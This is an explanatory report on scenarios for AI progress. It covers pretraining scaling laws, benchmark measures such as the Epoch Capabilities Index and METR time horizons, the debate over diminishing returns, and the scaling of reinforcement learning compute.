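# Declining, linear or exponential: scenarios for AI progress when training methods change

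## Returns, inputs and the three scenarios

Artificial intelligence has improved quickly since the late 2010s, and the cost of improving it has risen steeply. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train each generation of models with more computation ("compute" for short, counted in arithmetic operations) than the last. The new models do better on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed way of marking them. Benchmark scores can climb steadily for years when plotted against release dates but show much weaker progress when plotted against compute, because each year's gains may require several times as much compute as the previous year's.

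Both charts are accurate, but they are easy to confuse, and confusing them matters more now that developers have changed their methods. Until about 2024, developers got most of their gains by training larger models on more text. Since then they have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, on models that reason at length before they answer, and on AI systems that help with AI research. The same compute, data and effort produce different gains in capability under each method, so a trend that held under the old mix could slow down, continue or steepen under the new one.

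### Where the compute goes

In pretraining, a developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. After each prediction, the training program compares it with the actual next token and adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the right token a little more probable. Researchers call the average remaining error the loss. Loss falls in a regular way as compute, data and the number of parameters grow, and a curve fitted to such a relationship is called a scaling law. Because people write about nearly everything, a network that predicts text well picks up much general knowledge.

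Reinforcement learning (RL) usually starts from a pretrained model and trains it on its own attempts at tasks. The model might produce a hundred attempts at a maths problem. A program checks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning behind the correct ones more likely. The scarce input is tasks that can be scored reliably. Programming problems with automatic tests suit RL much better than essays, whose quality is harder to judge. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts.

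Inference compute is the computation spent each time someone uses the finished model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and it can use more compute by writing more steps or by trying several times and picking the best attempt. The developer pays for training once, but inference costs money on every question. A high score that needs a lot of inference compute is therefore a different result from the same score at a few cents per answer.

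### What the yardsticks measure

A single benchmark cannot measure progress for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer separate them. There may be no test on which a model from 2020 and one from 2026 both score well above the minimum and well below the maximum.

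The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to get round this. It gives each model one score, which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that every model has a single capability K and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and that the expected score is

score = σ(α(K − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

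The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and α sets how steeply the score rises around that point. No model has to take every benchmark. If models A and B both took an easy one, and B and C both took a hard one, the fit can place all three on the same scale. The 2025 version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

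The units of this scale have no natural meaning. Adding the same constant to every K and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every K and D while halving every slope. Epoch AI therefore had to fix the scale by choice, and set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. It makes no sense to call GPT-5 "15% more capable", but differences between scores can be compared. The distance between those two models is 20 points, and a line of scores that gets steeper over time indicates faster progress. In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the logistic formula. A different S-shaped curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

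A single score also hides differences between subjects. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put it at 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software. Scores can shift too, because Epoch refits the whole model when new results arrive. Two months later, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Astra at 169, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The index still has two large advantages. It spans several training regimes (a regime is the mix of methods, data and feedback behind a generation of models), and its fit doesn't use dates or compute, so a straight line over time is a finding rather than an assumption. From here on, unqualified "capability" means the ECI.

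The other common measure is the time horizon, from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR estimates the human time as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. AI agents (models connected to tools, working in many steps) then attempt each task six times. For every model, METR fits a logistic curve of success probability against human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is shorter.

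A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the agent itself usually finishes such a task several times faster than a person. Its chance of success varies between tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for someone who knows the code. The suite also has too few long tasks, and in May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe the capabilities that matter for AI research as getting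 harder to measure.

### Score against compute, score against time

Take an invented benchmark on which the score S depends on training compute C as follows:

S = 50 + 10 log10(C/C0)

A reference model with compute C0 scores 50. Ten times as much compute gives 60, and a hundred times as much gives 70. These returns are log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in the input adds the same number of points. Returns per unit of compute diminish fast. The first ten points take an extra 9 C0, the next ten take 90 C0, and the ten after that take 900 C0. This input curve relates scores to compute, so it doesn't show when a model will reach them.

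If developers multiply C by five every year, S gains about 7 points each year, because the base-10 logarithm of 5 is about 0.7. S therefore grows linearly while compute grows exponentially. More generally, if compute multiplies by g each year, S gains 10 log10(g) points a year, so the pace of progress depends on how fast compute grows, not on how much there already is. Growth of 2.5 times a year, the rate Bogaart and colleagues report for additions to the world's AI computing capacity since 2024, would give about 4 points a year instead of 7.

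The same formula can produce quite different histories, depending on how compute grows. In the table, compute grows by a fixed amount each year in the first case, by a fixed factor in the second, and by a factor that itself doubles every year in the third.

| Year | Fixed addition: C/C0 | S | Fixed factor: C/C0 | S | Doubling factor: C/C0 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0 | 1 | 50.0 | 1 | 50.0 |
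| 1 | 5 | 57.0 | 5 | 57.0 | 5 | 57.0 |
| 2 | 9 | 59.5 | 25 | 64.0 | 50 | 67.0 |
| 3 | 13 | 61.1 | 125 | 71.0 | 1,000 | 80.0 |
| 4 | 17 | 62.3 | 625 | 78.0 | 40,000 | 96.0 |

The input curve alone is not enough to predict which of these histories to expect. Nor can we work out the curve from yearly scores, because in real data the method changes along with the compute. In an early example, CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, extended one model's input curve and got a pass rate of about 80% for a billion-dollar version and 90% for a trillion-dollar one. The record pass rates were already higher than both, because people had found more inventive ways to use existing models.

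Better algorithms have a similar effect. In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, January 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord cites estimates that training compute was growing about fourfold a year, while algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together, that is roughly twelvefold annual growth in "effective" compute. On the invented benchmark, this would be worth nearly 11 points a year, against 6 for the growth in training compute alone. Ord points out that the shape of the input curve doesn't change. Each further ten points still takes ten times the compute, but from a lower starting point.

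Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has publicly shared the perplexity of its base models over the years and proposed it as a metric of progress. Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and a base model is one that has been pretrained but not trained further. We can't tell from these data whether returns have changed without the matching compute figures.

### The three scenarios

The scenarios describe progress over calendar time. The yearly gain on a named measure shrinks in a declining scenario, stays constant in a linear one, and keeps growing in an exponential one. The table shows one history of each kind, all with the same diminishing returns to compute.

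In a declining scenario, the yearly gain shrinks, but models still improve every year and may become very capable after enough years. "Exponential" is a slightly loose term here. In a strictly exponential curve, the yearly gain grows by a constant percentage, while the gains in the table's last case are 7, 10, 13 and 16. The exponential scenario includes both kinds of growth because what matters for planning is that the gain increases each year.

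A single speed-up does not make progress exponential. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an investigation of Anthropic's internal research that METR published in November 2026. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI had been rising at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The change is large, but moving from one constant rate to a higher one produces two linear stretches with a kink between them. Progress would be exponential only if the rate kept increasing.

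### The label depends on the measure

Epoch AI noted that, at the ECI's launch, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If this rule of thumb holds and the best model gains 10 points every year, a horizon of 1 hour grows to 4 hours after one year, 16 after two and 64 after three. The same models then fit the linear scenario when measured on the ECI and the exponential scenario when measured in hours of human work, where the yearly gains are 3, 12 and 48 hours.

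Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship and found that a model's horizon in minutes is about exp(3.69K − 4.58), where K is its score on their scale, which has different units from the published index. The fit has an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). They put GPT-4 at 1.60, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.97, OpenAI's o1 at 2.28 and GPT-5 at 2.65, so each step is about a third of a unit. The formula converts those scores into roughly 4, 15, 46 and 181 minutes. The fit is approximate (METR's own figure for GPT-5 is 137 minutes), but it shows how roughly equal steps in the score correspond to rapidly growing steps in the horizon.

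The time horizon is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30, but outside that range the usual assumption was close to right. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the horizon doubles at a constant pace from 3 minutes to 5 hours, progress measured by difficulty speeds up after about 30 minutes.

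The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of scale. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam looks at work inside OpenAI instead of benchmark tasks. He reports that the length of tasks models complete there at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The data cover only four months at one company, but it is quite possible that progress is exponential on well-defined tasks with automatic marking and slower on the messier tasks that make up most working days.

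### Two meanings of "diminishing returns"

Ord's paradox is that scaling up AI models has been a great success, yet the scaling laws that inspired it describe very poor returns. One of his examples is a chart that OpenAI released with o1, an early reasoning model. It shows accuracy on a hard high-school mathematics contest rising smoothly with the compute used in training and in answering. The compute axis is logarithmic, so the straight lines mean that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

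Ord's other example is OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes twenty doublings of compute, or about a millionfold increase. Ord told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that runs an interview podcast, that developers did increase compute by that much. The next halving would take another millionfold increase. The law also provides another case in which the scenario label depends on the measure. If compute grows fivefold a year, loss falls by about 8% of its current value each year, so the yearly reduction keeps shrinking. This is a declining scenario when progress is measured by loss, although the same compute growth gave a linear one on the invented benchmark.

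Ord does not conclude that scaling was a mistake. Early models were so small that developers could multiply the cost thousands of times and still afford the result. In the Forethought essay, he also grants that usefulness may grow much faster than accuracy, so terrible returns in accuracy could still be good returns on the money. Whether they are is an empirical question that can't be answered from the exponent in a scaling law.

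The pseudonymous writer Gwern uses "diminishing returns" differently. In November 2024 Bloomberg reported that a new OpenAI model, known internally as Orion, had missed its performance targets. The economist Scott Sumner took the report as support for his suspicion that returns to data diminish severely. His example was a reader who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks and will not know ten times as much after a hundred more. Gwern replied in the comments under Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns* that this was true but had never been news. Returns had diminished from the start, researchers had measured by how much, and developers used those measurements to design their models. A result "worse than extrapolation of the known scaling power laws" would be news, and this is how Gwern defines the phrase in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*.

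On that reading, the Orion story left open the important question of why the model disappointed, and Gwern listed several possible explanations. The training run might have failed for technical reasons. The model might have had only ten times GPT-4's compute, whereas earlier generations had each used a hundred times more than the last, in which case the scaling law predicted only a modest gain. It might have predicted text worse than it should have, or predicted text as well as expected without doing better on benchmarks, or done better on benchmarks without users finding it more useful. Only some of these would be bad news for further scaling, and outsiders would struggle to tell them apart because the product would be disappointing in every case.

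From here on, "diminishing returns" means that each equal gain on a stated measure takes more of a stated input than the last. This is the ordinary meaning, and the one in Ord's paradox. Gwern uses the phrase for a result worse than the fitted scaling law predicts, which this report calls a "shortfall". Diminishing returns are compatible with all three scenarios, as the table shows. A shortfall is evidence that the input curve has changed or that the fitted law was wrong.

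## Pretraining: what more compute and data buy

Developers can rarely afford to train a model at full size more than once, so they use a scaling law to choose its size and amount of training text before they know how good it will be. A team trains many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, records the loss of each, fits a curve to the results and extrapolates it to the full-size run. It can test the curve by leaving some pilot runs out of the fit and checking whether the curve predicts them. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) shows that even when the curve passes this test, the uncertainty grows with every further multiple of compute beyond the largest pilot run, because extrapolating further magnifies any error in the slope.

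### The loss formula

The best-known law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models at the laboratory DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens of text, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can know whether a writer's next word will be "big" or "large". A/N^α is the extra loss from using a finite model, and B/D^β the extra loss from training on finite text. A and B set how large these two penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. If α is 0.35, ten times the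 parameters cut A/N^α by about 55%.

Zhao and Ren work through one explanation for why the penalties follow power laws, based on how rare different patterns in text are. Suppose the r-th most common pattern appears with a frequency proportional to r^−ζ, and adds an amount proportional to r^−b to the model's loss until the model learns it. After D samples, the model has seen most of the patterns common enough to appear at least once, and the loss from the rest falls as D^(−(b−1)/ζ). More text keeps helping, but the patterns it adds are rarer and usually matter less. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that a model learns a pattern the first time it sees it.

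*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered data for 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in one of the original charts, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. This was partly because of rounding (β was published as 0.28 rather than 0.2849). The original team also confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early. The refit gives E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

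Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. The example below starts from Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team trained to test its law, and raises compute tenfold twice, each time increasing parameters and text by the same factor.

| Compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Fall in loss | Loss above E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | – | 0.157 |
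| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.053 | 0.104 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.035 | 0.069 |

The second tenfold increase takes ten times as much compute as the first and gives two-thirds of the improvement. The unrounded original coefficients give reductions in loss of 0.067 and 0.047, so the pattern doesn't depend on which fit is right. Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the loss above E, and halving it takes roughly fifty times the compute.

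These returns are a little worse than log-linear, since each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the last. So when compute grows by a constant factor each year, progress measured by loss again follows the declining scenario.

Model size and training data both have to grow. If a developer kept Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and enlarged only the model, the loss would stay above 1.892 however large the model became. The balanced hundredfold increase in the table already achieves a lower loss. A shortage of new text, which a later section covers, would therefore matter a great deal.

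### Kaplan against Chinchilla

Two years before Chinchilla, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) offered a rule, which much of the field adopted, for dividing a larger compute budget between parameters and text. It found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger and train it on less than twice as much text.

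Developers accordingly made their models larger but kept the amount of training data about the same. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Megatron-Turing NLG, from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion. All three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that these models were much too big for the amount of text they were trained on. In one of their methods, they fixed a compute budget, trained models of many sizes on it, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. Small models had too little capacity, and large ones used up the budget before they had trained on enough text. Across nine budgets, the best size grew roughly as the square root of compute, so parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. The formula gives the same result. At the best split, α times the size penalty equals β times the text penalty.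 *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that when α and β are nearly equal, the ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with compute. The ratio comes out at about 20.

Chinchilla tested the new advice with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, more than four times the text and about the same training compute. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. The refitted formula predicts a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. It also implies that a well-balanced model could have reached Gopher's loss with roughly half of Gopher's compute, so following the advice helped about as much as doubling compute.

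Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the two teams' results differed because of the learning rate, which sets how much each batch of text changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every run, so its short runs ended before the rate had come down. That would make training on less text seem less effective than it is.

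The suspicion was reasonable but mostly wrong. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt the earlier experiment and changed one part of the set-up at a time, using over 900 training runs. The table gives the exponent a in N ∝ C^a for one of the paper's two datasets.

| Set-up | a |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.84 |
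| Also count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay; tune batch size, learning rate and optimiser for each model size | 0.50 |

(Kaplan's team had measured 0.88 itself and got to 0.73 by correcting for batch size afterwards.)

The last layer turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. Leaving it out of the compute count understates the compute of the larger models by about 10% and of the smallest by about 90%, which tilts the curve. Kaplan's warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises slowly, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens. That was longer than some small models needed for their entire training, so completing it meant training them on more tokens than was optimal for their compute budget. Batch size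 had a similar effect, because with half a million tokens in every batch, the best small models got only a few hundred updates. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run moved the exponent by 0.03, although Hoffmann's team had thought this change decisive. The final set-up reaches an exponent of 0.50 without any decay.

All three real causes distorted the small models most, and the law was meant to extrapolate from small models to large ones. Its fit was excellent throughout, with an R² of 0.999 in Porian's reproduction of the wrong exponent. A clean straight line is evidence that the runs share a recipe, but not that the recipe is good.

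The laws also differ in a way that matters for forecasts. Kaplan's formula for compute, the power law with exponent −0.05 from Ord's example, has no E, so every tenfold increase in compute removes 11% of the remaining loss, although Kaplan and colleagues noted that the curve would have to flatten eventually. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in compute from a starting point of one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens removes 9.5% of the loss, so the two curves would be hard to tell apart at this scale. Starting from the Chinchilla model, the same increase removes only 2.7%.

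The advice to use 20 tokens per parameter didn't last for products either, because it minimises training compute and ignores the compute needed to run the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers now train small models far past this ratio so that they need less compute to run. Meta trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. The formula predicts a loss of 2.02, which is worse than Chinchilla's despite slightly more training compute, but the model is about one-ninth the size.

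### From loss to usefulness: GPT-4.5

A lower loss is useful only if it improves the answers users see. The first tenfold increase in the table above raises the probability the model assigns to the correct next token by about 5% on average. Even smaller improvements can matter a great deal, since the one from Gopher to Chinchilla was half as large and came with a gain of 7.6 points on MMLU. But the gains were uneven. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Because loss is an average over all text, it is a poor guide to performance on any particular task, as a later section discusses in detail.

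GPT-4.5 shows what this can mean commercially. It was the finished version of Orion, the model whose reportedly disappointing results set off the argument about diminishing returns in late 2024. OpenAI released it in February 2025 and said that its gains were in line with scaling laws, so there was no shortfall in the sense used here. Within two months, OpenAI nevertheless announced that it would withdraw the model from its developer platform. It was charging thirty times as much per input token for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, and had cheaper models that did as well or better on much of the work that developers paid for.

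This fits the least dramatic of the explanations that Gwern listed for Orion. The model probably predicted text about as well as its compute implied, but the improvement wasn't worth the price to most users. Outsiders can't check whether its predictions were as good as its compute implied, because OpenAI did not publish the model's size or training compute.

GPT-4.5 looked worse because OpenAI already had reasoning models that beat it at contest mathematics, and a developer could spend money on reinforcement learning or longer answers instead of a larger base model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, but that more compute for the initial training also continues to improve capabilities. These findings are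 compatible because a larger initial training run can still improve a model even when spending the next dollar elsewhere would improve it more.

### Has pretraining stalled?

The claim that model scaling is over is at least two years old. By December 2024, when Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl examined it, the prevailing story was that inference scaling would take its place. Willison (2024), in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, summarises the reason people gave, which was that no laboratory had produced a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4. This argument is based on products, and, as with Orion, a disappointing product can have several causes.

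In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker, who used to run AI research at the company Cohere, argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. According to Dubach (2026) in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, her evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, with 4.5% as many parameters, outperforms BLOOM 176B. Two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, show the same trend.

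A small model can make up for having fewer parameters by training on more data, but that doesn't explain why Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon. Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and used about five times as much training compute as Llama-3 8B, and the Chinchilla formula predicts a lower loss for Falcon (1.93 against 2.02). Llama-3's better performance must have come from something outside the formula, such as cleaner text, a better design or better post-training. So Hooker is right that compute alone is a bad predictor of performance across training recipes.

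More compute can still improve models trained with the same recipe. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama-3, for example, beat the smaller Llama-3. A better recipe lowers the whole loss curve, and a developer who has it can still move further along that curve by using more compute. Evidence that scaling itself is failing would have to come from models of different sizes trained in the same way, with the larger ones falling short of the fitted scaling law. Comparing a 2024 model with a 2023 model can't show this, because their training recipes differ.

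Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to take stock of AI every five years. The panel's first takeaway in November 2026 was that scaling powered the main advances of the past five years but is running into limits on data and compute, which shifts the frontier towards reasoning and inference (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). The panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more in the next phase (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*).

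AI100 should not count as independent support for Hooker's argument, because she was one of the panel's 12 members. She also has a commercial interest in the question, though neither fact makes her argument wrong. *Why Cohere’s ex-AI research lead is betting against the scaling race* describes the startup she founded as a bet that scaling is reaching its limits.

The limits the panel describes, scarce text and expensive chips, are limits on inputs. They slow the growth of N and D in the loss formula but don't change A, B, α or β. Gains per year would shrink because developers bought less compute and data, but the same N and D would still give the same loss. The panel doesn't forecast a general slowdown. Its last takeaway, in Smith's list, is that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

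Bengio and colleagues report, however, that developers continue to train larger models with improved performance, and have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. This spending suggests that the companies expect further gains, and their expectation is some evidence because they see their own loss curves. OpenAI's perplexity figures can't settle how much more compute helps unless we know how much compute was used. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic can't settle it either, since better pretraining data, better reinforcement learning or both could have produced it.

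A comment in the forum thread *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* offers a different explanation for the apparent pause. The commenter argues that developers have had enough compute to train much larger models, but most of the hardware for running them could not serve models of that size efficiently. Nvidia's 2026-generation systems suit models with many trillions of parameters, which are compute-optimal for 2024 budgets. Newer budgets would justify models with tens of trillions, but these need Google's Ironwood chips or an Nvidia system that won't be plentiful until about 2029. The commenter therefore expected the next step in scale in late 2026 or early 2027, from companies with access to Google's chips. If that is right, a lack of suitable hardware was holding pretraining back, and a run of modest gains from it is weak evidence about the next few years.

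Outsiders can compare GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 by their benchmark scores and prices, but to place either model on a loss curve they would need its parameter count, its number of training tokens and its loss on a shared text. To see whether the curve has bent, they would need the same figures for several models trained with one recipe. Developers have become less willing to publish this kind of information. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that data sources and compute are among the areas with low scores, and that most developers release models without the training code.

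## Reinforcement learning: how far the gains scale

Developers rapidly increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning (RL) after the first reasoning models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts the increase from OpenAI's o1 to o3 at more than tenfold and describes a similar jump from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. The gains were large, but a tenfold increase is easy to afford when the starting amount is tiny. How much more progress RL can bring depends on how much each further tenfold increase improves models and what it costs.

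### One training step

In the set-up that Khatri and colleagues use, the model writes 16 attempts at a maths problem with a known answer, each with up to about 14,000 tokens of reasoning and solution. A program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four attempts are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt has an "advantage" (its score minus the average) of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. The training program then makes every token in the right attempts slightly more probable and every token in the wrong ones slightly less, in proportion to the advantage. Each batch covers 48 problems, and the updated model then starts on the next one.

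Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, even if a correct attempt includes a page of wasted work or an incorrect one goes wrong only in the last line. The method relies on many attempts, because useful steps should appear more often in successful ones. When all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is slow because a right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, and only when both results are equally likely. If the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, a score is worth about 0.08 bits on average. Pretraining on 14,000 tokens of text gives the model a correct answer for each token. Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

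Longer tasks make this worse. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the electronics company Xiaomi, the average attempt is 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long. Xiaomi therefore spends compute on scoring attempts better, using a grading model that compares the attempts at a task with one another, so two programs that pass the same tests can earn different scores. For the larger of Xiaomi's two models, grading accounts for 12.7% of the RL cost.

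RL can nevertheless take a model past its human examples, because the score depends only on the result. In pretraining, a model gets the lowest loss by predicting what a person would have written, mistakes included. In RL, it can find a method that nobody wrote down, and training will strengthen that method if it works. DeepMind's AlphaGo began by imitating human players, while its successor AlphaZero skipped that stage and became stronger through self-play alone. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) explains that skipping imitation is not yet practical for language models because there are so many possible texts that an untrained model would almost never produce a successful one for training to strengthen.

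Researchers disagree about how much RL adds to what the pretrained model could already do. A common test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a model from Alibaba, on maths problems. Its success rate per attempt on AIME 2024, a high-school contest, rose from 15.7% to 33.5%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 90% of the problems and the trained one 83%. This gap is weak evidence that RL narrows a model's range, because it comes from two problems out of 30, one of which the original model solved in three of its 1,024 attempts and the other in only one. On BoxNet, a planning task, training raised the success rate per attempt from 3.8% to 9.9% and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

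Shen and colleagues pretrained small language models on human chess games, then trained them with RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also raised correct moves with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it strengthened some wrong moves too. So RL does more than sharpen existing preferences, at least in chess. Making a rare success common is also valuable in itself, because a method that appears once in a thousand attempts is of little use unless someone can identify it.

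### Where a recipe levels off

Khatri and colleagues describe the returns to RL compute with the curve

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B).

C is the RL compute and R(C) is the pass rate. R0 is the pass rate before RL, and A is the ceiling it approaches as compute grows. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is a sigmoid when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. The table uses invented values: R0 = 0.20, A = 0.80, B = 1 and Cmid = 1,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour).

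| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Points added by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25.5% | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 24.5 |
| 10,000 | 74.5% | 24.5 |
| 100,000 | 79.4% | 4.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 79.9% | 0.5 |

In this run, each of the two tenfold increases in compute from 100 to 10,000 GPU-hours raises the pass rate by about 25 points, but the next tenfold increase adds only about 5. A developer who extrapolated from the first two gains might therefore overestimate the third. If RL compute grew tenfold a year, the pass rate would look linear for two years and then follow the declining scenario.

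The study behind the formula used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, most of them on a model with eight billion parameters. The researchers set aside 1,000 problems from a collection of about 53,000, trained on the rest, and measured the pass rate on the reserved problems every 100 steps. They first tried design choices in short runs, then combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL and tested each component by removing it. In these tests, they fitted the curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours and checked it against the next 8,000.

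In the largest run, scores between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours fell close to a curve fitted to the first 50,000. The same was true of a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, when a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours was extended to 45,000. Three repeats of ScaleRL gave ceilings within about two percentage points of one another.

These are good results for a method that had no reliable forecasts before, but they cover only a doubling or tripling of compute, on problems like those in training. A doubling is also an easy test once a run has flattened. In the invented example, going from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds only 0.6 points, so almost any flat curve would pass.

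Different recipes have different ceilings, which is the more useful finding for forecasters. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. Precision matters there because the software that generates attempts and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and RL is very sensitive to the mismatch. Larger batches and longer attempts also raised the ceiling, but both slowed early progress, so someone comparing short runs would have picked the wrong option. Other choices mostly affected how soon a run approached its ceiling. Removing a single component from ScaleRL, the combined recipe, usually lowered efficiency but left the ceiling nearly unchanged.

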